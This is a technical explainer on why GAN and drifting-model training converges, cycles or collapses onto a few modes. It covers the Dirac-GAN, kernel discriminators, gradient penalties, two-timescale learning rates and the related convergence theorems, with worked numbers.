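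If each sample counts toward its own average, the field is zero at the match. The samples at 1 and 1.5 now start with fields of about $-1.22$ and $-1.21$. As they follow the field in small steps, they slowly move together and stop near 0, a few thousandths apart. The training loss is then zero, but the samples miss half the data. This does not contradict the proof for the Gaussian kernel, because the field is zero only at the generated samples. It is about 4 at $x=3$, which does not affect the loss because the loss averages over generated samples only.

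Gretton and colleagues derived the general strength of this missing pull by placing both distributions on the same two points in different proportions. Suppose the points are 4 apart, the real data are split evenly, and the generator puts only 10% of its samples on the left. With the same kernel, a sample on the right moves left at a speed of $4\times10^{-7}$. Its average speed would be 1.8 under the gradient flow of half the squared Wasserstein-2 distance, which is based on optimal transport. In a two-dimensional test by Deng and colleagues, a generator that started on one of two modes did spread to both, but this depends on a kernel wide enough to reach the other mode.

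### The same update as a kernel classifier

With a Gaussian kernel $e^{-\|x-y\|^2/\tau}$, the drifting field is a GAN gradient that needs no training. The weighted averages $m_p$ and $m_q$ are the ones that appeared in the gradient of a discriminator trained on noisy images, and

$$V(x) = \frac{\tau}{2}\,\nabla_x \log\frac{p_\tau(x)}{q_\tau(x)}$$

where $p_\tau$ and $q_\tau$ are the two distributions after adding Gaussian noise of variance $\tau/2$ to each coordinate. This is the score difference again, for blurred densities instead of exact ones.

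*Learning Discriminative Geometry for Drifting Models* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) proves that drifting gives the generator exactly the same gradient as training it to raise a discriminator score computed directly from the batch. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the two blurred densities, both estimated from the batch, $f(x)=\log\hat p_\tau(x)-\log\hat q_\tau(x)$, and the generator's loss is $-\tau f$ (Proposition 1). Both computations must use the same batch, bandwidth and rule for whether to leave a sample out of its own average, and both must treat the points in the averages as fixed. The result covers one step, not a whole training run, and it does not make drifting equivalent to a GAN whose discriminator is a neural network.

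The Laplace kernel has no such exact formula. For small bandwidths, *A Unified View of Score-Based and Drifting Models* (2026) proves that its attraction equals the blurred score times a constant multiple of $\tau^2$, plus an error proportional to $\tau^4$. The two kernels also performed similarly in the experiments of Deng and colleagues, with an FID of 8.46 for the Laplace kernel and 9.19 for the Gaussian.

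But blurring breaks the earlier guarantee that the KL divergence falls at every moment. Gretton and colleagues show that to descend the KL divergence between the blurred distributions, a flow must average the score difference over noisy copies of each sample, whereas drifting evaluates it at the clean sample. Arjovsky and Bottou made the same distinction when they also added noise to the generated samples in the generator's update. *Convergence rates for generative drifting flows* (Stéphanovitch and Aamari, 2026) proves that the Gaussian drifting field is not the Wasserstein gradient flow of any sufficiently smooth functional. The field can still lead to the data, but convergence proofs have to analyze it directly.

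### How fast drifting converges

Stéphanovitch and Aamari did this assuming infinitely many samples and perfect optimization. Suppose the real data are spread evenly around a circle and the generated density has a slight ripple with $n$ waves. The ripple shrinks exponentially at a rate that depends on $n$. The table compares the rates for a bandwidth of 1 with the rate if both densities were known exactly.

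| Waves around the circle | Exact densities | Gaussian kernel | Laplace kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.00009 | 0.074 |
| 10 | 100 | $2\times10^{-20}$ | 0.020 |

With exact densities, the finest ripples vanish first. Blurring removes these ripples from the densities used to compute the field, so the field barely corrects them and they survive almost indefinitely in the generated distribution. The theorem quantifies this for the full nonlinear flow on a torus. Among targets of smoothness $\beta$, the worst KL divergence at time $t$ is at least of order $(\log t)^{-\beta}$ with a Gaussian kernel. For $\beta=1$, halving this bound means squaring the training time. With a Laplace kernel, the bound falls as a power of $t$, which is faster but still much slower than exponential decay.

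A narrower kernel captures finer detail but acts over a shorter distance, as the points at 0 and 4 showed. Turan, Dufour and Ovsjanikov, who found the problem with fine ripples in an earlier linearized analysis, proposed shrinking the bandwidth during training. Stéphanovitch and Aamari instead average the field over a continuous range of bandwidths, with more weight on the narrower ones. They prove exponential convergence for smooth targets close enough to a uniform or standard Gaussian distribution. Real datasets are not close to either, and the guarantee does not extend to a finite set of bandwidths. Deng and colleagues had already combined three bandwidths on ImageNet, which lowered FID to 8.46, from 8.67 with the best single bandwidth.

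A finite number of samples adds its own error. *Finite-Particle Convergence Rates for Conservative and Non-Conservative Drifting Models* (2026) bounds the particles' mean squared velocity, averaged over a run of length $T$. For fields built from kernel gradients, and leaving out constants, the bound is

$$\frac{H_0}{NT} + \frac{1}{N h^{n+2}} + h^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of particles, $h$ the bandwidth, $n$ the dimension and $H_0$ a measure of the initial mismatch. The middle term comes from each particle's interaction with itself and grows without bound as $h$ shrinks, while the last term grows with $h$. If the omitted factors stay constant, the best choice of $h$ leaves an error of order $N^{-2/(n+4)}$. Reducing this error tenfold takes a thousand times as many particles in 2 dimensions and a trillion times as many in 20. The bound may be pessimistic, and a small velocity does not by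 itself mean the samples are close to the data.

### Images need a learned space

Zhang and colleagues trained Drifting Models on raw pixels of CIFAR-10 and reached an FID of only 124.94. Changing the bandwidth did not help. Over four values from 0.002 to 2, FID stayed between 134 and 376 during runs of 10,000 steps. They also used the kernel's density ratio to classify images as real or generated, and on pixels it did little better than chance. Deng and colleagues could not make the method work on ImageNet without an encoder either, even on compressed images. (Their pixel-space result of 1.61 refers to what the generator outputs. The field still came from an encoder's features.)

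Zhang and colleagues isolate one cause with a synthetic example. The data form eight clusters on a ring of radius 2, and each point also has 30 coordinates of Gaussian noise. The squared distance between clusters on opposite sides of the ring is 16. The noise adds about 60 to the squared distance between any two points, and this addition varies by about 15 from pair to pair. The kernel therefore often gives more weight to a point in the wrong cluster than to one in the right cluster, and the field changes erratically between neighbouring samples.

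Zhang and colleagues fixed this by training an encoder $E$ alongside the generator and computing the kernel on $E(x)$. The encoder starts as the identity function, so training begins in pixel space. Before each generator step, the encoder is updated once on the cross-entropy loss for telling real images from generated ones, with the kernel's log density ratio as the score. This is how a GAN trains its discriminator, except that a fixed formula turns the features into a score. In the learned space, the synthetic field lined up much better with the field computed from the two meaningful coordinates.

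On three datasets of small images, the full method lowered FID by about 82 to 95% compared with drifting on pixels, including a drop from 124.94 to 12.81 on CIFAR-10. Shorter runs of 10,000 steps separate the effect of the encoder from that of the method's other change, a cap on how far a sample can move in one step.

| Learned encoder | Capped movement | FID on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 150.49 |
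| No | Yes | 126.33 |
| Yes | No | 27.41 |
| Yes | Yes | 21.57 |

Most of the improvement comes from the encoder, as the ablations by Deng and colleagues on ImageNet also suggest. Their generator trained to minimize the MMD on compressed images had an FID of 214.6. Computing the field on features at several scales lowered it to 18.61, and all their other changes together lowered it to 8.46. A better encoder then lowered it to 3.36. Pretraining that encoder took about 22 hours, compared with 37 hours for training the largest generator.

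These results suggest that a discriminator for images both learns features in which real and generated images differ in informative ways and estimates from those features which kind of image is more common nearby. A kernel can make this estimate without training, but so far learning the features has needed a network, trained either in advance or against the generator. The gradient must also pass back through that network to reach the image, so the direction in which pixels change still depends on what the network has learned.

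Zhang and colleagues tested the role of the kernel formula by replacing it with a trained network that outputs the score. Training became much worse, with or without the learned encoder. However, they tried only one such design, and an ordinary GAN with spectral normalization, whose score also comes from a trained network, reached 28.59 in their main comparison. The experiment supports using the kernel formula within their method but does not show that learned scores are worse in general.

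## If the direction is right, why can training still cycle or diverge?

The discriminator keeps learning while the samples move, so a slope that was right when the discriminator learned it can be wrong once the samples have moved. To isolate this delay, Mescheder and colleagues built the Dirac-GAN, which has only two parameters. All the real data sit at 0, and the generator places every sample at a single position $t$. The discriminator's score is a line through the origin, $f(x)=sx$, so its input gradient is the slope $s$ everywhere.

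For this pair of distributions, a discriminator with one adjustable slope is as good as one that can be any function. Maximizing the original GAN objective over all slopes gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two points, up to constants, just as maximizing over all functions does. More discriminator capacity would therefore not fix the training problem described next.

### One real point and one generated point

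Write $\phi(u) = -\log(1+e^{-u})$ for the logistic loss. The discriminator raises, and the generator lowers,

$$\phi(-st) + \phi(0)$$

If both take very small gradient steps at the same time, the position and the slope change at the rates

$$\dot t = \phi'(-st)\,s, \qquad \dot s = -\phi'(-st)\,t$$

The factor $\phi'(-st)$ is always positive (it equals $D(t)$, the weight of the saturating loss), so the sample moves in the direction that raises the score. The slope falls while the sample is to the right of the data and rises while it is to the left.

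Suppose training starts with the sample at 1 and a flat discriminator. The discriminator tilts its line downwards, and the sample begins to move left, toward the data at 0. The slope keeps getting steeper while the sample is to the right of 0. It is steepest, at $-1$, when the sample reaches 0, so the sample moves past the data. The discriminator begins to flatten its line only after that. By the time the line is flat again, the sample is at $-1$, and the process repeats in mirror image.

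The path is an exact circle. Multiplying the first equation by $t$ and the second by $s$ and adding them gives

$$\frac{d}{d\tau}\,\tfrac12\big(t^2+s^2\big) = \phi'(-st)\,(ts - st) = 0$$

where $\tau$ is training time. The input gradient points at the data while $t$ and $s$ have opposite signs and away from it while their signs agree, and each case covers half the circle. On a small circle each also takes half the time. On a circle of radius 1 the sample spends about 42% of its time moving away, because the saturating loss slows it down on the approach, when the discriminator is fairly sure that it is generated.

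*Stabilizing GANs Under Limited Resources via Dynamic Machine Ordering* (DeOliveira, 2023) turns those signs into a training rule. The rule updates only the generator while the signs differ and only the discriminator while they agree. With the Wasserstein loss and a step size of 0.1, it brought the Dirac-GAN within $10^{-21}$ of the solution. The sample stays still after overshooting until the discriminator's slope changes sign. The slope is then still close to zero, so the sample moves back in small steps, and each overshoot is at most 1% of the one before. A neural discriminator has no single slope to check, so for full GANs DeOliveira compares the discriminator's scores on a real batch with its scores on a generated batch.

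### Eigenvalues and step size

Close to the solution, where $t$ and $s$ are both near 0, the factor $\phi'(-st)$ is almost constant and the equations become linear:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\dot t\\ \dot s\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & \phi'(0)\\ -\phi'(0) & 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}t\\ s\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix is the Jacobian of the training dynamics, and its eigenvalues are $\pm i\,\phi'(0)$. An eigenvalue pair $-a \pm ib$ means that the distance to the solution shrinks like $e^{-a\tau}$ while the parameters rotate around it at rate $b$. Here $a = 0$, so nothing pulls the parameters inward. For the logistic loss, $\phi'(0)=\tfrac12$ and one rotation takes about 12.6 units of time.

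Actual training takes steps of some size $h$, and a step along the tangent of a circle ends slightly outside it. Simultaneous updates multiply the distance to the solution by

$$\sqrt{1+h^2\phi'(0)^2}$$

With $h=0.1$ the circle grows by about 0.125% per step and doubles in about 555 steps, or a little over four laps. A smaller step size slows the growth but does not stop it. Mescheder and colleagues prove that the distance increases at every step from every starting point. Other games can have the same problem. *On Convergence of Gradient Descent Ascent* (2022) cites earlier results in which equal step sizes led to cycles or divergence even when the objective was convex for one player and concave for the other, the easiest kind of game.

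Alternating updates do better but still don't converge. If the generator takes $n_g$ steps and the discriminator $n_d$ steps in turn, the eigenvalues of the Jacobian for a full round lie on the unit circle as long as $h\,\phi'(0)\sqrt{n_g n_d}\le 2$. The parameters then don't spiral outward, and Mescheder and colleagues saw stable cycles in simulations. Extra discriminator steps make the parameters circle faster but don't make them converge.

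The non-saturating loss has the same eigenvalues, but its nonlinear terms pull inward. With infinitely small steps, the distance to the solution shrinks roughly like $\sqrt{8/\tau}$, so getting within 0.01 takes about 80,000 units of time. With simultaneous steps of finite size, this weak pull balances the outward drift on a circle of radius about $\sqrt{2h}$. At $h=0.1$, the sample ends up oscillating about 0.45 to either side of the data, wherever it started.

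### A penalty on the slope

When the sample is exactly on the data, $t=0$, so $\dot s=0$ and the discriminator's line does not flatten, however steep it is. Any nonzero slope then pushes the generator off the data, even if it started there.

Mescheder and colleagues therefore charge the discriminator for its slope with R1 or R2, weighted by $\frac g2$. In the Dirac-GAN the slope is the same at the real and the generated point, so both penalties equal $\frac g2 s^2$. The discriminator's equation becomes

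$$\dot s = -\phi'(-st)\,t - g\,s$$

and the Jacobian at the solution gains an entry in its lower right corner:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0 & \phi'(0)\\ -\phi'(0) & -g\end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues solve $\lambda^2 + g\lambda + \phi'(0)^2 = 0$, which gives

$$\lambda = -\frac g2 \pm \sqrt{\frac{g^2}{4}-\phi'(0)^2}$$

Both eigenvalues have a negative real part for every positive $g$, so training that starts close enough to the solution now converges to it, provided the steps are small. The parameters spiral inward when $g < 2\phi'(0) = 1$ and approach the solution without rotating when $g \ge 1$.

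| Penalty weight $g$ | Eigenvalues | Time to halve the distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $\pm 0.5i$ | never |
| 0.3 | $-0.15 \pm 0.48i$ | 4.6 |
| 1 | $-0.5$ (twice) | 1.4 |
| 10 | $-0.025$ and $-9.97$ | 28 |

A very strong penalty slows training because it keeps the discriminator nearly flat, so the sample hardly moves. At $g=1$, a sample that starts near the data with a flat discriminator moves to the data without crossing 0, so its gradient never points away from the data.

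The step size also limits the penalty weight $g$. For simultaneous updates, an eigenvalue pair $-a\pm ib$ is stable only if $h < 2a/(a^2+b^2)$. With $h=0.1$, $g$ must therefore be above 0.025 to outweigh the outward drift and below about 20 to keep the slope's updates from overshooting.

### Why a Wasserstein critic keeps circling

A Wasserstein GAN uses $\phi(u)=u$ and keeps the critic's slope between $-1$ and $1$. With the data at 0, the best slope is $-1$ when the sample is to the right of the data and $+1$ when it is to the left, so it jumps as the sample crosses 0. Each gradient step changes the critic's slope by only $h|t|$, where $t$ is the sample's position, so the steps shrink as the sample gets closer to the data. With $h=0.1$ and a sample that has overshot by 0.05, turning the slope from $-1$ to $+1$ takes 400 critic steps, while five critic steps per generator step would change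 it by 0.025.

Mescheder and colleagues prove that a Wasserstein GAN with a fixed step size and a fixed number of critic steps does not in general converge here. If the parameters did approach the solution, the critic's slope would eventually stay strictly inside its limits, where the updates are linear. But simultaneous linear updates move the parameters away from the solution and alternating ones make them circle it, contradicting the assumption that they approach it. If the critic instead reached its optimum before every generator step, the sample would stay within one step of the data.

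WGAN-GP's second problem is its 1-centred penalty. The critic's slope should be 0 at the solution, but the penalty pushes hardest there. In the Dirac-GAN, suppose the critic has a slope near $-1$ and the sample has just passed the data. Flattening the slope would first raise the penalty, so the critic is stuck in a local optimum with the wrong sign. With the usual penalty coefficient of 10, it stays there until the sample is 20 units past the data. A neural critic can change its score in one place at a time and need not take that long to correct itself, so the figure of 20 is specific to this toy model. WGAN-GP also works in practice, which Mescheder and colleagues acknowledged but did not explain.

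### Noise as a penalty

Instance noise does make the Dirac-GAN converge. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on both points, the eigenvalues are

$$\lambda = \phi''(0)\,\sigma^2 \pm \sqrt{\phi''(0)^2\sigma^4-\phi'(0)^2}$$

For the logistic loss, $\phi''(0)=-\tfrac14$, so the two formulas imply that noise of variance $\sigma^2$ acts near the solution exactly like a penalty of weight $g=\sigma^2/2$. Once noise has spread the real data over both sides of 0, a tilted line gives some real data low scores, and a low score raises the logistic loss more than an equally high score lowers it. With the linear Wasserstein loss, $\phi''=0$ and the two changes cancel, so noise provides no damping, but a zero-centred penalty still does.

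*Stabilizing Training of Generative Adversarial Networks through Regularization* (2017), by Roth, Lucchi, Nowozin and Hofmann, had already replaced noise with a penalty on the input gradient. The connection follows from a short expansion. Adding a little noise to the input of a smooth function changes its average by $\sigma^2/2$ times its Laplacian, the sum of its second derivatives. Applied to both halves of the GAN objective, this produces two kinds of term. One kind contains the Laplacian of the score, and these terms cancel when the discriminator is optimal. The others add up to

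$$-\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[D(1-D)\,\|\nabla f\|^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\big[D(1-D)\,\|\nabla f\|^2\big]\Big)$$

which is a penalty on the squared input gradient at real and generated samples. At the solution $D=\tfrac12$, so the weight $D(1-D)$ is $\tfrac14$ everywhere, and for the Dirac-GAN the sum is $\frac{\sigma^2}{4}s^2$, the same $g=\sigma^2/2$ again.

R1 and R2 drop the weight $D(1-D)$, and each keeps only one of the two averages. Near the solution, this changes only the strength of the damping. Early in training, real and generated samples are easy to tell apart, so the discriminator is confident and $D(1-D)$ is almost zero. The noise-derived penalty then has little effect, while R1 and R2 still limit the discriminator's slope. R1 and R2 therefore approximate added noise well near the solution but poorly at the start of training.

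Roth and colleagues point out that their penalty also avoids the sampling variance that comes from adding actual noise in a high-dimensional space. They compared the two methods at a batch size of 64, using one to eight noise vectors per image. The penalty stabilized training over a broad range of noise levels and gave considerably better images than training without it.

### What carries over to networks

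The same problem can occur with images as with single points. If the data lie on a thin surface, the discriminator can tilt its score in a direction perpendicular to the surface without changing the score of any real image. Once the generated samples are also on the surface, this tilt doesn't change the loss, but it pushes the samples off the surface.

The proofs for networks turn this into a condition on a matrix. Let the generator match the data and the discriminator return 0 on them. Changing the generator then makes no difference to the objective to second order, because a discriminator that is flat around the data gives every nearby generator the same result. The Jacobian is therefore

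$$J=\begin{pmatrix}0 & -B^{\top}\\ B & -Q\end{pmatrix}$$

with the generator's parameters first. $B$ holds the discriminator's reaction to a change in the generator, and $Q$ the pull of the discriminator's own loss back toward zero. If $Q$ is positive definite, and $B$ registers every change in the generator, all eigenvalues have a negative real part. To see why, take an eigenvector with generator part $a$ and discriminator part $b$, scaled to length one. The real part of its eigenvalue is $-\bar b^{\top}Qb$, which is negative unless $b=0$. But if $b=0$, the second row gives $Ba=0$, so $a=0$ as well, and an eigenvector cannot be zero.

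So the generator has no damping of its own, and everything depends on $Q$. Without a penalty, the logistic loss gives

$$Q = -2\phi''(0)\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[\nabla_\psi f(x)\,\nabla_\psi f(x)^{\top}\big]$$

where $\psi$ stands for the discriminator's parameters. $Q$ thus measures how much each parameter changes the scores of real data. In the Dirac-GAN the real point is at 0, where the score is 0 whatever the slope, so $Q=0$.

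Nagarajan and Kolter (2017), in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable*, proved the positive result. If training starts close enough to the solution and takes small steps, it converges at an exponential rate, with no need for an optimal discriminator in between. Their theorem assumes that

- the generator can match the data, and the discriminator is then zero on them;
- the loss is strictly concave at zero, so $\phi''(0)<0$;
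- nearby solutions are merely other parameter settings for the same solution;
- every generator close to the solution has the same support as the data.

The Dirac-GAN breaks the last condition, since a point that moves at all leaves the support. Wasserstein GANs break the second, and Nagarajan and Kolter show that they can cycle forever even when the data are spread out. In their example, the data and the noise are both uniform on $[-1,1]$, the generator is $G(z)=az$ and the discriminator is $f(x)=wx^2$. With the logistic loss, the eigenvalues at the solution are $-0.05\pm0.33i$, so each cycle reduces the parameters' distance from the solution to about 39% of its previous value. With the linear loss, the eigenvalues are $\pm\tfrac23 i$, which gives pure rotation. Nagarajan and Kolter's remedy changes only the generator's loss, adding the squared gradient of the objective with respect to the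 discriminator's parameters. This makes both kinds of GAN locally stable, and in the Dirac-GAN it pulls the sample directly toward the data.

A thin distribution with nonzero width meets the condition on supports, but this does little to help convergence. Adding noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to both points of the Dirac-GAN is equivalent to giving the data and samples that width. At $\sigma=0.1$, the eigenvalues are about $-0.0025\pm0.5i$, so the distance to equilibrium halves only about every 22 laps, and simultaneous updates diverge unless the step size is below 0.02.

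Mescheder and colleagues drop the condition on supports and add R1 or R2 instead. The penalty adds a second term to $Q$, $g\,\mathbb{E}_p[\nabla_{\psi}\nabla_x f\,(\nabla_{\psi}\nabla_x f)^{\top}]$, which measures how much each parameter changes the slope at real data. This term discourages tilts perpendicular to the surface. Under assumptions otherwise close to those of Nagarajan and Kolter, both simultaneous and alternating updates converge locally at an exponential rate, even for data on thin surfaces.

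The theorem covers what happens near a perfect solution, with exact gradients and small enough steps, but does not estimate how near or how small. It also assumes that the generator can produce the data exactly, which no image generator can. In the test closest to the theory, Mescheder and colleagues trained six architectures on four two-dimensional datasets and tuned every method. Runs with R1 and R2 ended slightly closer to the data in Wasserstein-1 distance than runs with WGAN-GP or no penalty. The small difference suggests that the cycles of the Dirac-GAN are much milder in ordinary networks. The unpenalized runs had reached stable solutions of another kind, in which the discriminator does not become flat around the data. Experiments on images are a better test of whether the penalties are useful.

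### Two learning rates

If the discriminator reacts too late, letting it learn faster might help. In *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) gave the two networks separate learning rates and proved that training then converges to a local Nash equilibrium, where neither network can improve by changing its parameters slightly. On four image datasets and one text dataset, this rule gave better results than ordinary training for DCGAN and WGAN-GP.

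The proof applies a 1997 theorem of Borkar. Both learning rates shrink over time, but the generator's shrinks faster, so the generator eventually barely moves relative to the discriminator. The theorem assumes that, for each fixed generator, the discriminator's training has a point that attracts it, and that this point moves smoothly as the generator changes. It also assumes that the generator, trained against these points, is attracted to a solution. The theorem thus assumes that training converges when the discriminator keeps up, and proves that a slow enough generator lets it keep up.

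The Dirac-GAN does not satisfy the assumption. With the logistic loss, a steeper line always improves the discriminator's objective unless $t=0$, so there is no best slope to converge to. With the Wasserstein loss, the best slope jumps. Mescheder and colleagues tried two time scales on the Dirac-GAN and saw no improvement. Fiez and Ratliff (2020) explain why in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*. If the discriminator's learning rate is $r$ times the generator's, the eigenvalues are $\pm i\sqrt r\,\phi'(0)$, so a larger ratio only speeds up the rotation. Heusel and colleagues mention that weight decay, a penalty on the size of the parameters, can make their assumption hold. In the Dirac-GAN, weight decay on the slope is the same as R1, so it supplies the missing damping.

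The claim about Nash equilibria does not follow either. Consider a game in which the generator lowers, and the discriminator raises,

$$-x^2+4xy-y^2$$

For a fixed $x$, the discriminator's best response is $y=2x$, which gives the generator a loss of $3x^2$. Taking this response into account, the generator should choose $x=0$. But if $y$ is held at 0, the generator's loss is $-x^2$, which falls as $x$ moves away from 0 in either direction, so the origin is not a Nash equilibrium. Gradient training still converges to the origin whenever the discriminator learns faster than the generator, because the Jacobian then has a negative trace and a positive determinant. When the two learn at the same rate, training circles the origin instead.

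Game theorists call such a point a local minimax point, or Stackelberg equilibrium. It is the best choice for a player who moves first and knows that the other will respond. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (2019), by Jin and colleagues, showed that as the ratio of learning rates goes to infinity, the stable points of training are exactly the local minimax points, apart from degenerate cases. Fiez and Ratliff proved that a finite ratio is enough to make any given strict minimax point stable, where "strict" means that the relevant curvatures are not zero. They also observed that under the usual GAN assumptions the solution is never a strict Nash equilibrium, because the generator's own curvature there is zero.

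Degenerate cases matter for GANs because the unpenalized Dirac-GAN is one. A large timescale ratio can even hurt convergence in these cases. *Two-timescale Extragradient for Finding Local Minimax Points* (2023) proves that, beyond some ratio, training almost never converges to certain non-strict minimax points.

With a penalty, Fiez and Ratliff prove local convergence for every ratio, so the ratio affects only the speed. In the Dirac-GAN with $g=0.3$, raising the ratio from 1 to 8 increases the decay rate from 0.15 to 1.2 per unit of time, but raising it further to 16 lowers the rate slightly, to 1.07. With $g=1$, raising the ratio from 1 to 8 cuts the rate from 0.5 to 0.26. The spiral at $g=0.3$ and ratio 8 converges faster than paths without rotation, so some circling does not mean training is failing. Fiez and Ratliff's image experiments also showed a trade-off between the penalty and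 the ratio.

### Convergence without a falling divergence

*Many Paths to Equilibrium* (Fedus et al., 2018) argues that a GAN need not lower a divergence at every step. The survey *Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) cites it as evidence that regularization makes a difference across losses and architectures.

In the Dirac-GAN with a penalty of $g=0.3$, the sample converges to the data, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence stays at $\log 2$ the whole way. The Wasserstein-1 distance, which is $|t|$ here, falls in the long run but not steadily. A sample that starts close to the data overshoots by about 37% of its initial distance, turns back, and overshoots again by less.

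The eigenvalues correctly predict all this behaviour, unlike the divergence between the real and generated distributions. However, they describe training only near a solution, while the divergence gives at least some information about generators far from one. The Dirac-GAN has a single real data point, so it cannot show how generated samples spread across several.

### A steady loss and an unsteady generator

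The same example shows that the loss can look flat on a plot even when training has not converged. The loss depends on the product $st$. On a circle of radius 0.1, the sample swings between $-0.1$ and 0.1, but the product stays within 0.005 of zero and the loss stays within 0.0025 of the value it would have at convergence.

Bozza, Calivà and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Air Shower Simulation*, encountered something similar when they trained a GAN on two million simulated air showers to generate the muons that reach the ground. An air shower is the cascade of particles set off when a cosmic ray hits the atmosphere, and simulating one in detail is slow. They used WGAN-GP with four critic steps per generator step and a critic learning rate four times the generator's.

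The critic's loss settled around epoch 500 of 4,000, but the generator did not settle. Bozza and colleagues saved the generator every 30 epochs and compared the number of particles per shower in its output with the training data. At some checkpoints the generated distribution covered only part of the real one, at others it missed a different part, and good and bad versions kept alternating until the end of training. The Dirac-GAN predicts this behaviour for WGAN-GP with a limited number of critic steps, but random batches could also contribute, and nobody computed the eigenvalues of this network.

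No single epoch was clearly the best, so they pooled several. They kept the 57 checkpoints after epoch 500 whose particle counts were within a Wasserstein distance of 0.1 of the training data, and drew the same number of showers from each. The pooled showers had a distance of 0.04, lower than any single generator's.

Pooling samples from several checkpoints works when the checkpoints miss different parts of a broad distribution. It would not help the Dirac-GAN, where the pooled samples would lie on both sides of the data. Averaging the generator's parameters works better there because the mean of $t$ over a full lap is exactly 0, the location of the data. Many GANs are evaluated with a running average of the generator's parameters, and Fiez and Ratliff report that researchers credit its success to its damping of rotation and batch noise.

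## Why do generated samples gather on a few modes?

The Dirac-GAN has one real point, so its sample can circle the data but cannot settle on the wrong part of them. When the data have several modes, generated samples can gather on a few and leave the rest empty. The two-Gaussian example gave part of the reason, which is that a missing mode exerts almost no pull on samples, even with an optimal discriminator. This explains why samples rarely move to a distant mode, but not what keeps them where they are or why the whole generated distribution jumps from mode to mode in some runs.

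Researchers have offered four explanations. A real point may hold more than its share of generated samples because the discriminator's influence reaches only a short distance. The loss may have valleys at collapsed states. The discriminator may forget the modes that the samples have left. Finally, a discriminator step may improve the scores of generated samples while worsening those of real ones.

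### How many samples one real point can hold

*Instability and Local Minima in GAN Training with Kernel Discriminators* (Becker, Pandit and colleagues, 2022) lets generated samples move freely, with no generator network. The discriminator is a kernel function trained with the linear loss, minus a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|f\|^2$ on its size. The kernel $K$ is usually the Gaussian RBF kernel with width $\sigma$. The paper's isolated points model assumes that the real points are so far apart, relative to $\sigma$, that each generated sample is affected by at most one of them.

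Each real point $x_i$ has a probability mass $p_i$, and each generated sample has a fixed mass $\tilde p_j$. The mass difference at a real point is its own mass minus the mass of the samples in its neighbourhood $N_i$:

$$\Delta_i = p_i - \sum_{j\in N_i}\tilde p_j$$

Suppose that all these samples sit exactly on the real point and the discriminator has settled. The score nearby is then

$$f(x) = \frac{\Delta_i}{\lambda}\,K(x,x_i)$$

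If the real point has more mass than the samples on it, the score peaks there, and samples that stray a little move back. When the samples have more mass, the score has a minimum there instead, and samples that stray a little keep moving away. Theorem 1 shows that, for small learning rates, the samples are stable on the real point when $\Delta_i>0$, and unstable when $\Delta_i<0$ and there are at least two of them. Two samples can move away in opposite directions, so their effects on the discriminator's slope cancel and nothing pushes them back. A single sample with slightly too much mass can stay, because the discriminator reacts to its movement.

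Corollary 1 applies this to equal numbers of real and generated points, all with the same mass. If every generated sample sits on some real point, the arrangement is stable only when each real point has exactly one generated sample on it. Exact collapse onto one real point therefore cannot last in this model.

Samples can still gather *near* one real point. By Theorem 2, several samples can rest stably around the same real point, at a distance of at most a constant times $\sigma$. For two samples on a line with equal masses, this happens $0.68\sigma$ to either side of the real point, where the pull of the real point balances the push of the other sample. With two real points in total, the squared MMD is 0.40 in this state, but 0.5 when one sample sits on a real point and the other is out of reach of both real points. Moving a sample to the empty real point would therefore first raise the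 MMD, so the gradient keeps it where it is. A little jitter frees samples that lie exactly on top of each other, but not samples in this state.

The theorem limits how many samples one real point can hold this way, and the limit depends on the dimension. The proof shows that the samples lie in directions more than 60 degrees apart, which allows at most two on a line and five in a plane. The theorem does not limit their mass, so a few samples can have far more probability than the real point.

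Theorem 3 concerns a generated sample that is too far from every real point to be affected by any of them. The discriminator keeps lowering the score at the sample's current position, so a moving sample leaves a trail of low scores behind it, and the resulting slope pushes it onward. If the penalty is weak enough, the sample can travel in a straight line at constant speed, in any direction. The speed is roughly $\tilde p\sqrt{\eta_g\eta_d}$ per step, where $\eta_g$ and $\eta_d$ are the learning rates of the generator and discriminator.

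Becker and colleagues simulated the model with four real points on a circle of radius 1 and with ten points on a sphere in ten dimensions. They used as many generated samples as real points, learning rates of 0.001 and 40,000 steps, and ran 100 trials for each kernel width. At these settings, a runaway sample in the four-point test would travel about ten times the circle's radius. With very narrow kernels, samples wandered off, and the generated distribution could end up further from the real one than it started. At $\sigma=0.6$, one run ended with two samples at the same real point. With very wide kernels, the discriminator was almost linear and the samples swung back and forth.

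Another experiment replaced the kernel with ordinary ReLU networks of width 400. In wide networks, adding layers narrows the effective kernel. Networks with one or two layers hardly reduced the distance to the data, while networks with four layers worked much better. The shallow networks failed in the same way as wide kernels, so the best kernel width depends on the spacing of the data, and a kernel can be too wide as well as too narrow.

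### Learning rates and kernel width

*Local Convergence of Gradient Descent-Ascent for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Becker, Pandit and colleagues, 2023) calculates the exact eigenvalues of training near a real point. When the real point has more mass than the generated points near it, training is stable if $\eta_d < 2/\lambda$ and $\eta_g < \lambda\sigma^2$. Halving the kernel width $\sigma$ therefore cuts this limit on the generator's learning rate $\eta_g$ to a quarter.

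Narrowing the kernel speeds up convergence only down to a certain width, below which the speed depends only on the penalty. For small learning rates, that width is $\sqrt{\mu\tilde p\Delta_i}/\lambda$, where $\mu$ is the generator's learning rate divided by the discriminator's. With a real mass of 1, a generated mass of 0.8, equal learning rates and $\lambda=1$, the width is 0.4.

The formulas also suggest that weak damping explains some of the swinging in the 2022 simulations, where $\lambda$ was 0.01. For a lone sample with the same mass as its real point, the swing would have shrunk by only about 18% over the run.

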